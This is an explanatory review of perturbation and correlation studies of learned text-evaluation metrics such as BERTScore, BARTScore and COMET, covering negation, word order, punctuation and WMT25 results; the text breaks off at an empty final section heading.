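# Do learned text-similarity metrics reward meaning or surface form? Perturbation tests of BERTScore, COMET, BARTScore and later evaluators

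## How learned metrics score a text and how perturbation tests probe them

Automatic evaluation metrics are programs that score the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation or a summary. They are meant to match human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use metrics to compare different systems or versions of the same system. Most metrics compare a candidate, the machine-written text being scored, with a reference, a text that a human wrote from the same input. Some also use the source, the text that the machine translated or summarized. Older, string-based metrics count shared words or characters. Learned metrics, which spread from about 2019, use a neural network trained on large amounts of text and sometimes also on human quality ratings.

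Learned metrics are appealing because they might score a text's meaning regardless of its wording. Perturbation tests check whether they do. A researcher makes one known change to a candidate text, such as inserting "not" or lowercasing every letter, and compares the scores before and after. Knowing what to expect from such a test requires knowing how the metric computes its score.

### Counting shared words

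*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an error by BLEU, the most common metric in machine translation. For the reference *people like foreign cars*, BLEU scores *people like visiting places abroad* higher than *consumers prefer imported cars*, even though the first is about travel and the second means nearly the same thing as the reference.

For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A brevity penalty lowers the score of candidates that are too short. In the example, the good paraphrase has one of its four words in common with the reference and no two-word sequence. The travel sentence has two of its five words in common with the reference, as well as the sequence "people like". Another string-based metric, chrF, compares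 runs of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit when the same word has a different ending but none when "imported" replaces "foreign".

Metrics that count matching words can also give high scores to texts whose meaning has changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU, when it matches two-word sequences, only mildly penalizes changing *A because B* to *B because A*, since nearly all the sequences within A and B stay the same. BLEU also penalizes negation only mildly. If a candidate copies a 20-word reference but adds "not" in the middle, the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 20/21, 18/20, 16/19 and 14/18, and BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.87. Adding "really" in the same place lowers BLEU by the same amount, even though it changes the meaning much less.

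### BERTScore: matching tokens by similarity

BERTScore replaces exact word matching with graded similarity. It passes each text through an encoder, a neural network such as BERT that was trained to predict hidden words from their context. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors are called contextual embeddings because a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. BERTScore then compares tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

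Write x₁ … xₖ for the vectors of the reference and y₁ … yₘ for those of the candidate, each scaled to length 1, so that the cosine is simply the product xᵢ · yⱼ. Every token takes its most similar partner in the other text, whatever the other tokens have taken. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. Recall averages over the reference tokens, precision over the candidate tokens, and F1 combines the two:

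R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This small example uses invented similarity values. The reference is down the side, and a slightly longer version of the good paraphrase is across the top.

| | most | consumers | prefer | imported | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| like | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
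| foreign | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| cars | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

Recall is the average of the largest number in each row, (0.80 + 0.84 + 0.86 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.865. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column, (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.84 + 0.86 + 0.96) / 5 = 0.792. F1 is 0.827. The word "most" has no close match, which lowers precision but doesn't affect recall. BLEU would have counted one matching word.

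BERTScore users can weight tokens by inverse document frequency (idf), so that words found in few reference sentences count for more. They can also choose the encoder. Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, for English and a multilingual BERT for most other languages. Because raw scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the range, users can also rescale them. Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline b from a million randomly paired sentences and report (R − b) / (1 − b) instead of R, and likewise for P and F1. Rescaling doesn't change which of two candidates scores higher, but it makes the difference between them look larger. If b is 0.85, for example, a raw drop from 0.93 to 0.91 becomes a drop from 0.53 to 0.40.

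Lowercasing a candidate leaves its meaning intact, but the effect on the score depends on the encoder. A case-sensitive encoder has different tokens for "Paris" and "paris", so the vectors shift and the score should drop. If the encoder lowercases all its input, the score would not drop. Two people can therefore both run BERTScore and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is sensitive to case.

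The formulas contain no term for position, so if the vectors stayed fixed, reordering the candidate's words would not change the score. Any sensitivity to order has to come from the encoder, which gives a token a somewhat different vector when its neighbors change. Zhang and colleagues tested roughly this on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as *Flights from New York to Florida* and *Flights from Florida to New York*. They measured the chance that a true paraphrase outscores a pair that differs in meaning, where 0.5 is guessing. On ordinary question pairs, BERTScore's F1 reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707. On the swapped pairs, BERTScore fell to 0.685 and BLEU to 0.527. The encoder therefore supplies some information about order, but a pair with a different meaning still scores higher nearly a third of the time. A BERT classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.831,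 which suggests that this kind of network can learn more about order than greedy matching uses.

An added "not" behaves like "most" in the table. Recall barely changes, since every reference token still has its match. If the new token's best match has similarity s and the other vectors don't change, precision falls by (P − s) / (m + 1). With P at 0.9 and s at 0.5, that is 0.067 in a five-word candidate and 0.013 in a thirty-word one. The penalty shrinks as the sentence grows, even though "not" changes the meaning just as much, and a harmless word that is equally hard to match lowers precision by the same amount. Idf weighting probably makes this worse, because "not" is common and so gets little weight.

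### BARTScore: the probability of one text given another

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, dispensed with matching. Their metric uses BART, a network that reads one text and writes another, and that learned to do so by restoring text which its developers had damaged. Such a network assigns a probability to each next token. BARTScore feeds it a text x, forces it to write a text y, and records how probable it found each token of y along the way:

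BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Yuan and colleagues write the formula as a weighted sum with equal weights for all tokens. They also tried weighting tokens by idf, weighting them by prior probability, and ignoring very common words, but none of these beat equal weights. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the averaged form shown above. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, scores are negative, and better texts score closer to zero.

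Suppose that BART has the reference as input and gives the four words of *consumers prefer imported cars* probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −1.61, −0.69, −0.92 and −0.22, and the score is their average, −0.86. (The numbers are again made up.)

The choice of x and y decides what the score measures, and Yuan and colleagues distinguish four uses:

| Direction | What a high score indicates |
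|---|---|
| source → candidate | the candidate is a likely thing to write given the source; used for factual accuracy, and also for fluency and coherence |
| reference → candidate | the candidate contains little that the reference would not lead one to expect (precision) |
| candidate → reference | the candidate makes the reference easy to produce, so it covers the reference's content (recall) |
| average of reference → candidate and candidate → reference | overall overlap in content; used for translation |

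The effect of a perturbation on BARTScore depends a good deal on the direction of scoring. When the score is the probability of the candidate, an unexpected word can lower it sharply, because the logarithm has no lower bound. If the added "not" has a probability of 0.01, its logarithm is −4.6, and the average in the four-word example falls from −0.86 to −1.61. In a thirty-word sentence with the same starting average, it falls only to −0.98, so length dilutes the penalty here as it does in BERTScore, though the penalty starts out much larger. When the score is instead the probability of the reference given the negated candidate, we would expect a small drop, because BART can still copy nearly all the words it needs from the candidate.

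Shuffling a candidate's words should lower its score sharply when BART scores the candidate as output, because each token's probability depends on the tokens just before it, and in a scrambled sentence almost every token follows the wrong one. The drop may be smaller when the candidate is the input, because BART was trained to restore damaged text. Lowercasing names and sentence openings should follow the same pattern, since the lowercase forms are improbable as output but easy to correct as input.

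A score based on probability penalizes unusual wording even when it is correct. Yuan and colleagues found that adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text raised BARTScore's correlation with human ratings for German–English by three percentage points. They treat the phrase as a useful prompt, which it is, but the result also means that two words with no content of their own changed the scores enough to reorder translations.

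### COMET: predicting a human rating

Unlike BERTScore and the basic form of BARTScore, COMET learns from human judgments of quality. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (*COMET*, 2020) built it at the translation company Unbabel as a network that predicts the score a human rater would give. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes the framework as an encoder followed by a pooling layer and then a predictor.

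The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, which covers many languages, so the source can go in alongside the texts in the target language. It processes source, candidate and reference separately. For each token COMET mixes the vectors from the encoder's different layers, with weights that it learns in training, and then it averages all the tokens of a text into a single vector. The result is three vectors, s for the source, h for the candidate and r for the reference. From these COMET assembles a longer one:

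[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the bars mean the absolute difference at each position. These products and differences make it easy for the next stage, a small feed-forward network, to detect where the candidate differs from the other two texts. The network turns the long vector into one number, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce the squared error between this number and the human rating. Rei and colleagues left out the bare source vector because including it improved results in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and only slightly.

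COMET also has a ranking version, trained on pairs of translations in which raters preferred one over the other. Training adjusts the vectors so that the preferred translation is closer than the other to both the source and the reference, by at least a set margin. At test time, the model computes a translation's score from the harmonic mean of its distances to the source and the reference.

The ratings COMET learns from may matter as much as its architecture. One version was trained on HTER, the number of edits a human made to correct a translation, relative to its length. A missing "not" takes only one edit to fix, so a reversed meaning counts as a small error. Another version used MQM, a scheme in which trained annotators mark each error and its severity. In Unbabel's variant, a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times as much. A metric trained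 on those scores could learn to treat a lost negation as serious, provided that its training data, 12,000 rated translations of customer-support messages, included enough examples.

COMET's response to these perturbations is harder to predict. Averaging token vectors discards word order, so shuffling affects the score only through the encoder's contextual vectors, as in BERTScore. An added "not" contributes one part in m + 1 to the average and may also change its neighbors' vectors. But the final network can amplify a small shift if it learned from the ratings that such shifts go with lower quality. The effect of changing case depends largely on whether raters marked translations down for case errors. Scrambled or entirely lowercase sentences are presumably rare in the output of real translation systems, and training does not ensure sensible scores for kinds of text it did not include.

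COMET-QE, the reference-free variant, omits the reference and everything that COMET computes from it. It compares the candidate only with the source, which is in another language. This comparison is weaker because, as Rei and colleagues note, citing earlier work, the vector spaces of different languages line up poorly inside such encoders. The score therefore depends more on h, the candidate's own vector, which carries information about fluency. A reference-free metric might thus learn to reward a well-formed sentence largely regardless of how well it translates the source. COMETKiwi, a later reference-free metric from the same family, encodes candidate and source together, which at least allows tokens in one to influence the vectors of the other.

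### Agreement with human ratings

None of these papers validated its metric mainly by asking what happens to a negated sentence. The normal procedure is correlation. Researchers collect translations that humans have rated, run the metric on them and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. They do so at two levels. At system level, each translation system gets one average score from the humans and one from the metric. At segment level (a segment is a sentence or a short paragraph), the comparison concerns individual translations, usually as pairs. A common statistic for pairs is a variant of Kendall's tau:

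τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that the metric orders as the raters did, and D is the number that it reverses or leaves tied. A τ of 0 means the metric agrees with the raters on half the pairs, and 0.5 means it agrees on three quarters.

The two levels can give very different impressions of the same metric. On Chinese–English translations from 2018, BERTScore's system-level correlation was 0.988, but its segment-level τ was 0.264, which means it ranked about 63 pairs in 100 correctly. For German–English in 2019, Rei and colleagues report a segment-level τ of 0.053 for BLEU, barely better than chance, 0.190 for BERTScore and 0.202 for the ranking version of COMET. Those data excluded pairs whose human scores differed by 25 points or less. Individual human ratings are noisy, so no metric could reach 1, but that noise hardly accounts for the whole gap. System-level correlations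 are high because errors on single sentences cancel out when scores are averaged over a test set.

A specific failure may not show up in either number. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of translations, of which 15 hinge on a negation. One metric gets 80 percent of all pairs right, for a τ of 0.60. A second metric also gets 80 percent of the other 985 pairs right, but gets all 15 negation pairs wrong. Its τ is 0.576, and so small a difference would not suggest that it cannot detect negation. At system level, the failure does not show up at all if all systems drop negations about equally often.

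A metric can also correlate with human ratings without measuring meaning. Translation systems that write fluently also tend to translate accurately, so a metric that responds only to fluency will agree with raters who judged both. Conversely, Rei and colleagues remark that human ratings capture much more than semantic similarity, so a metric that measured similarity of meaning perfectly would still not correlate perfectly with those ratings.

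### How the metrics stand now

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main comparison of translation metrics, and its 2025 edition has direct evidence on that second problem. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 evaluators over 16 language pairs, including two "sentinel" metrics. The organizers include these because they lack information that a proper metric needs. Sentinel-cand receives only the candidate, so it cannot check whether the candidate is a translation of the source.

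The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure measures how closely an evaluator's statistical conclusions about pairs of systems match those supported by the human scores. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that the evaluator ranks as the raters did, including ties.

| Evaluator | Compares the candidate with | System level | Segment level |
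|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted to grade | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (similar in design to BERTScore) | reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

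Lavie and colleagues observe that the sentinels rank low, as they should. But COMETKiwi-22 ranks below sentinel-cand at both levels, and GPT-4.1 ranks slightly below it at segment level. COMETKiwi-22 has access to the source, while sentinel-cand scores the candidate alone. This result does not prove that COMETKiwi ignores the source, but it shows that a metric can reach a respectable correlation on these data without checking meaning, so such a correlation is weak evidence that a metric does check it.

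The simple metrics also did surprisingly well. chrF, which counts matching character sequences, beat COMET-22 at both levels, after several years in which trained metrics had led. Lavie and colleagues do not claim to explain this fully. They had chosen difficult source texts, the segments were longer than in earlier years, and many of the languages were new to the task. They did isolate one cause, which is that some developers now tune their translation systems to score well on COMET or related metrics. A metric is unreliable on text that has been optimized to score well on it. When the organizers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's did not change.

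Metrics that rely heavily on the reference are also less reliable when the reference is poor. In some language pairs, human raters scored the reference above every machine translation, and in others they scored several machine translations above the reference. From the first group to the second, system-level agreement with human raters fell by 0.148 for BERTScore, about as much as for the string-based metric BLEU (0.151). It fell by only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text.

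Language models have since become more competitive as evaluators. WMT (2026) continued the combined task with more weight on judging translations in context. One entry, described in *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), consists of a commercial model, GPT-5.4, and a carefully chosen prompt. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human ratings at system level better than traditional neural metrics do. This is consistent with the subtitle of the 2026 WMT findings, "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", as it appears in the references of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models. BERTScore and COMET are no longer the strongest evaluators available, but both remain standard points of comparison, and researchers still know more about their failures than about those of the newer systems.

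### Minimal pairs

A perturbation test avoids the difficulties of correlation by comparing scores within minimal pairs, each consisting of an original candidate and a copy that differs from it in only one respect. The source, reference, topic and language are the same for both, so the difference between their scores is the effect of the edit. Scores are hard to compare outside minimal pairs. For example, *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of artificial translations with controlled quality, gave evidence that nine representative metrics score languages on different scales, so the same score may not mean the same quality in two languages.

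The simplest summary of results over many pairs is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric scores the better text strictly higher. DEMETR, a large diagnostic set for translation metrics, uses this measure. The size of the score drop is also informative, but interpreting it requires knowing how large a difference matters on that metric. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems must score before one can be 80 percent confident that human raters would also find a significant difference. The required gap was 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.014 for BERTScore and 0.017 for COMET-22. These thresholds apply to averages over a whole test set and are of little use for judging a single sentence, but they show that a change in the second decimal place may be negligible on one metric and substantial on another.

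Perturbation tests need to measure both whether a metric's score falls when an edit changes the meaning and whether it holds when an edit changes only the form. Suppose the candidate *The committee approved the plan* matches its reference word for word. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" reverses the meaning, while replacing it with "endorsed" largely preserves it, but BLEU falls by the same amount both times. A study that tried only "rejected" would report that BLEU detects reversals of meaning, when it detects only that a word is different. BERTScore may separate the two replacements, but its design gives some reason to doubt it, because encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar sentences. The evidence that a metric responds to meaning is how much more its score falls for an edit that changes the meaning than for one of about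 the same size that preserves it.

Two of the test sets in the WMT25 findings illustrate each kind of failure. CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully but continue with fluent text that has no basis in the source. The score should fall because the meaning has changed, yet COMETKiwi and other reference-free metrics often rated such translations highly. GAMBIT+ uses sources that mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, and pairs a masculine with a feminine translation that match in every other respect. The source supports both equally, so their scores should be nearly the same, but all the evaluators analyzed showed statistically significant differences between the two. After normalization, the average gap was below 4 percent for some evaluators and above 70 percent for rankedCOMET, a version of COMET-22 with rescaled outputs.

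Not every edit fits under one of the two questions. Shuffling ruins the grammar, but readers can often still guess the meaning. Deleting a phrase removes content but also shortens the text, and the length alone might change the score. Lowercasing is the hardest to classify, because whether the score should hold depends on what it is meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues' human rating criteria include adequacy, which is whether a translation conveys the same meaning as its source, and fluency, whose definition explicitly includes capitalization errors. Lowercasing a sentence should therefore lower its fluency score but not its adequacy score, and most metrics return a single number for both.

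## How BERTScore responds to small edits

Perturbation tests predate BERTScore. Boag, Campos and colleagues (2016) modeled the tests in *MUTT* on software unit tests and sorted the edits into three classes. A meaning-altering edit turns "A man is playing a guitar" into "A man is not playing guitar", a meaning-preserving edit turns it into "A guitar is being played by a man", and a fluency-disrupting edit turns it into "A man a guitar is playing".

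A metric passes if it scores the original strictly higher than a copy whose edit alters meaning or disrupts fluency, or if its two scores are within 15 percent of each other when the edit preserves meaning. Boag and colleagues based their pairs on SICK, a collection of sentences describing images and videos, and scored both versions of each sentence against 5, 10 or 20 other descriptions of the same scene. They tested established metrics and a deliberately simple one of their own, which averages the word vectors of each text and takes the cosine between the two averages. It uses an older kind of word vector, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

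The table gives the percentage of tests passed with five references.

| Edit | To pass, the edited copy must score | BLEU | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" added before the action | lower | 97.5 | 72.8 |
| word replaced by its antonym | lower | 76.4 | 91.5 |
| phrases reordered | lower | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| active changed to passive | about the same | 7.6 | 84.9 |
| phrase replaced by a synonym | about the same | 45.0 | 98.3 |

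BLEU almost always fell when "not" appeared, but its score also moved by more than 15 percent for over nine in ten passive sentences. Adding references made this worse, because most of them were active too. Scores from the averaged vectors change little with rewording and not at all with word order, and they rank a negated sentence below the original less than three quarters of the time. When Boag and colleagues applied the 15 percent rule to the negated actions, every pair of scores differed by no more than 15 percent. That rule is easy to satisfy for any metric whose scores stay in a narrow band, as cosines between averaged vectors probably do. The same metric detected 98.2 percent of negated subjects, such as "There is no man playing a harp", which Boag and colleagues attribute to that edit changing about three times as many words.

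BERTScore also compares word vectors, but its vectors depend on context, which should help with both order and negation.

### Sentences that share nearly all their words

BERTScore scored 0.685 on PAWS, the word-swapping test described earlier, well above BLEU's 0.527, but BLEU is a weak baseline here. Zhang and colleagues also ran CharacTER, a metric based on counting character edits that has no representation of meaning, and it reached 0.650. CharacTER therefore matched most of BERTScore's advantage over BLEU, and the remaining difference of 0.035 is small for a test set of only 667 items.

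In the same comparison, a BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.963 on such pairs but only 0.351 on PAWS. Guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier must have treated shared words as a sign of shared meaning. It learned otherwise only from training on PAWS examples.

A classifier also has the advantage of processing both sentences together, whereas BERTScore encodes each one alone and then compares the vectors. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested this difference on pairs matched for word overlap from PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS. Even with 49,000 training pairs, classifiers given separately computed vectors did worse than one given the joint encoding. This held across several model families. As long as BERTScore compares sentences only after encoding them separately, a better encoder might not be enough to fix it on such pairs.

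Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, looked at less artificial errors. They mainly required a metric to score a correct translation above a flawed one, given the same reference. They first used TQ-AutoTest, a set of German sentences that each contain one linguistic difficulty, paired with correct and incorrect English translations. BERTScore met the requirement in 75.5 percent of cases and BLEU in 36.2 percent. BLEU did no better than random scores, which would succeed about 38 percent of the time because the correct translation had to beat two incorrect ones in 71 percent of the examples.

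BERTScore got every example right for ambiguous words, where a mistake usually puts an obviously wrong content word in the sentence. It was right on only 42.9 percent of the examples for function words and 40 percent for punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?" and one of the incorrect translations is "You're crazy, are not you?". Some categories may have had as few as five examples, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern fits a metric that averages over tokens.

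Hanna and Bojar's second dataset, PE2rr, gives the clearest evidence on whether BERTScore rewards wording or meaning. It contains German–English machine translations with their errors marked. Each comes with two correct versions, an independent human translation and a post-edit (the machine translation after a human has corrected it). Either correct version can serve as the reference, and BERTScore then scores the other one and the flawed machine translation against it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct version scored higher.

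| Error in the machine translation | Reference: independent translation | Reference: post-edit |
|---|---|---|
| wrong word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| wrong word | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| missing word | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| wrong inflection | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| untranslated word | 100.0 | 72.7 |

When the reference is independent, the two candidates are the machine's sentence and its corrected copy, which are close to a minimal pair. BERTScore nearly always scores the corrected copy higher, while BLEU does so less than half the time. When the reference is the post-edit, the flawed sentence shares most of its words with the reference and the correct one doesn't. BERTScore then does no better than chance except on untranslated words, and BLEU ranks the pair correctly less than 13 percent of the time. BERTScore can detect an error when the candidates are otherwise alike, but a difference in style easily outweighs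 the error.

In Hanna and Bojar's tests, BERTScore did well when the two candidates had similar wording, and badly when they differed in style and one of them happened to resemble the reference. This seems to contradict their suggestion that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones.

Hanna and Bojar's third experiment used essays by learners of English that 11 annotators had corrected independently. They took one annotator's corrected sentence as the reference and scored another annotator's version with one to five errors left in. The average score fell from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five, and they conclude that BERTScore ranks worse sentences below better ones. But scores for the fully corrected versions of the same sentences also fell, from 0.850 to 0.821, because annotators diverge more on sentences that need many corrections. Compared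 with the corrected versions, one error lowered the score by 0.009, three errors by 0.019, and five by 0.009. Sentences with five errors are probably longer, which would dilute the effect of each error. BERTScore penalizes grammatical errors on average, but this is weak evidence that the penalty grows with their number.

### Negation, word order, dropped words and repetition

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, sampled 2,000 English news texts from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and used each original as the reference for its own damaged copy, so an undamaged copy would get the top score. They swapped random pairs of words, dropped random words, or repeated a sequence from the end of a sentence, each in increasing amounts up to an extreme level. They also negated sentences with an automatic tool and dropped all words of one part of speech,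 such as nouns or determiners.

As more words were removed, BERTScore fell steadily to about zero, as it should. It also fell to zero under extreme repetition, while BLEU stayed at around 0.2. This is a little surprising, since greedy matching lets every repeated token match the same reference token. The drop presumably comes from the encoder, which gives repeated tokens different vectors in a looping passage. When all the words were shuffled, BLEU was near zero but BERTScore was still above 0.2.

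BERTScore's encoder seems to respond more to how unusual a word order is than to what that order means. This would explain why BERTScore falls for scrambled text yet does poorly on PAWS. Scrambling gives nearly every token strange neighbors, while swapping "New York" and "Florida" leaves each name where a place name would normally appear.

Negation had little effect on BERTScore. Its average for the negated texts was between 0.81 and 0.86, the same range as BLEU's, so it reacted to a reversal of meaning about as much as a metric that counts words. NUBIA and BLEURT, which were both trained to evaluate text, fell further, to 0.65 and 0.77, but they handled repetition badly. Removing determiners such as "the" lowered BERTScore less than it lowered BLEU, which is reasonable because the meaning usually survives.

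Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the negation tool was experimental and may have negated only one part of long news sentences. They also had no human ratings, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen. Boag and colleagues had already found that people disagree about this. Their annotators rated how related two sentences were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and ratings for pairs with a negated subject ranged from 2.5 to 4.5. The instructions were deliberately vague, and a sentence and its negation are closely related in that they concern the same thing.

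*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) used a better standard, comparing the score drops of 25 metrics with penalties that annotators gave each edit, from 0 for no difference to 10 for a drastic change. The survey *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists BERTScore among the metrics that had trouble with antonyms and negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes similar results from earlier work, in which metric scores fell after other perturbations but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

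### Why a reversal can cost less than a paraphrase

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a candidate copies a 20-token reference except for an added "not", whose best match has a similarity of 0.5. Recall stays at 1, precision becomes 20.5/21, and F1 falls by about 0.012. Now suppose instead that the writer replaces five words with good synonyms, each matching its counterpart at 0.85. Precision and recall both become 19.25/20, and F1 falls by about 0.038. The harmless paraphrase costs three times as much as the reversal. (The similarities are invented, and the example assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay fixed.)

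In a real encoder, adding "not" also changes the vectors of the other words. If it changed the vectors of "approved" and its neighbors enough, many matches would get worse at once, and the score could reflect the negation. The evidence suggests that in BERT the vectors don't change enough. The 2023 paper on negation-aware evaluation describes an experiment in which Allyson Ettinger gave BERT sentences like "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", with the category word hidden. BERT filled in the same category for both.

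This is a plausible result of training BERT to predict hidden words. A sentence and its negation mostly contain the same words, so ignoring "not" rarely leads to a wrong prediction. The same paper reports that BERT gave correct completions after further training on a negation task. The network can therefore represent negation, but its original training doesn't encourage this, and BERTScore uses the encoder without further training.

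Replacing a word with its antonym, such as "approved" with "rejected", doesn't even add a token that would lower precision, since the two words probably have similar vectors for the reason given earlier.

### Edits that should cost little

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) looks for the opposite error, where a small edit lowers the score too much. An adversarial attack is a program that tries many edits and keeps those that change a model's output most. The paper runs four such attacks against BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, using 19,000 German–English translations from the WMT competitions of 2012, 2017 and 2022. One attack, CLARE, hides a word and fills the gap with a language model's suggestion. The other three substitute words, delete words, or alter characters.

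An edit counted if it lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less fluent. Huang and Baldwin measured fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model (here GPT-2). They did not require edits to preserve meaning, because the usual tool for checking this is an embedding model with much the same weaknesses as the metric.

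For BERTScore, CLARE succeeded on about 99 percent of translations, word substitution on 71 to 76 percent and deletion on around 40 percent. Edits that lower the score are therefore easy to find, but the lower scores could be correct if the edits ruined the translations. To check, Huang and Baldwin asked ten fluent English speakers to rate how much of the reference's meaning each version expressed. The raters saw the original and edited translations side by side with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin expected this to make raters exaggerate the difference, which would work against their hypothesis. After quality checks, they had 10,080 ratings of 2,800 pairs.

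A metric overpenalizes when its standardized score drops more than the standardized human rating does. In one example, changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" lowered COMET by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. The metric's drop was significantly larger than the human one in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and attack.

That result needs some discounting because the attacks kept only edits that lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation, with no such condition on the human ratings. If two imperfect scorers rate the same edits and we select those where one score fell sharply, the other score will usually have fallen less, even if both scorers are equally good. The experiment shows that BERTScore can penalize a small edit much more than people would, but not how often it does so on unselected edits.

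BERTScore can also be tested without human raters. Because it measures the similarity of any two texts, it can compare an edited translation with both the original translation and the reference. If it rates the two translations as nearly identical, their scores against the reference should be nearly the same. Huang and Baldwin call violations of this rule "self-inconsistency". In their example, the reference is "There are many Latin American elements in its tempo and melodies" and the translation contains "a lot of Latin American ingredients". Inserting "good" before "Latin" moved the translation 0.27 standard deviations away from its original version but lowered its score against the reference by 0.40.

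With fixed vectors, greedy matching would normally produce a smaller drop against the reference than against the original translation. By the earlier formula, (P − s)/(m + 1), an extra word lowers precision more when P, the precision before the insertion, is higher, and P is 1 when a translation is compared with itself but lower when it is compared with the reference. The drop against the reference was larger, so either "good" had a much poorer match in the reference, or it shifted the vectors of nearby words such as "ingredients" away from their matches.

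Such cases are uncommon. CLARE found them for 3 to 6 percent of the translations it tried, and the other programs found them for less than 2 percent. They are also fairly mild, because Huang and Baldwin required a change of less than 0.3 in one comparison and more than 0.4 in the other.

Character edits rarely met the criteria. They succeeded against BERTScore on 7 to 11 percent of translations and produced no self-inconsistency, from which Huang and Baldwin infer that the metrics are insensitive to them. There is reason to doubt this, because language models assign misspelled words very low probability, so the fluency limit probably removed many misspellings before they could count. Misspellings should also lower BERTScore because of how BERT tokenizes them. Zhang and colleagues explain that BERT splits a word outside its vocabulary into several known pieces. If a typo splits "obesity" into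 three fragments, the reference token loses its exact match and precision averages over three poor matches instead of one good one.

*Pulling Out All The Full Stops* (Jwalapuram, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison, with no search and no fluency limit. It uses BERTScore to compare sentences in four languages with copies that differ only at the end, by one punctuation mark or one random character. The original sentence is the reference, so an exact copy would score 100. The table shows how many points the score dropped.

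| Edit at the end of the sentence | German | Japanese | Ukrainian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add a full stop | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| add a question mark | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| add a random character | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| delete a full stop | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| delete the last character of a word | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In German, Japanese and Ukrainian, adding a full stop lowered the score more than corrupting the last word. A full stop is a separate token, and if the reference has none, nothing in the reference matches it well. A word with a stray letter can still partly match the intact word. In English the ranking is sensible, with a typo lowering the score nearly three times as much as a full stop. The difference may come from the encoder rather than the language, since BERTScore usually uses a different encoder for English than for most other languages.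 Part of the penalty for question marks is fair, because a question mark can turn a statement into a question.

This matters because punctuation often differs for reasons unrelated to quality. Jwalapuram found that the source and reference ended in different punctuation in up to 5 percent of sentences in WMT's 2022 Ukrainian–English test set and up to 10 percent in the Japanese–English one. A system that copies the source's punctuation loses points on all of these sentences.

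### Newer tests and newer embedding models

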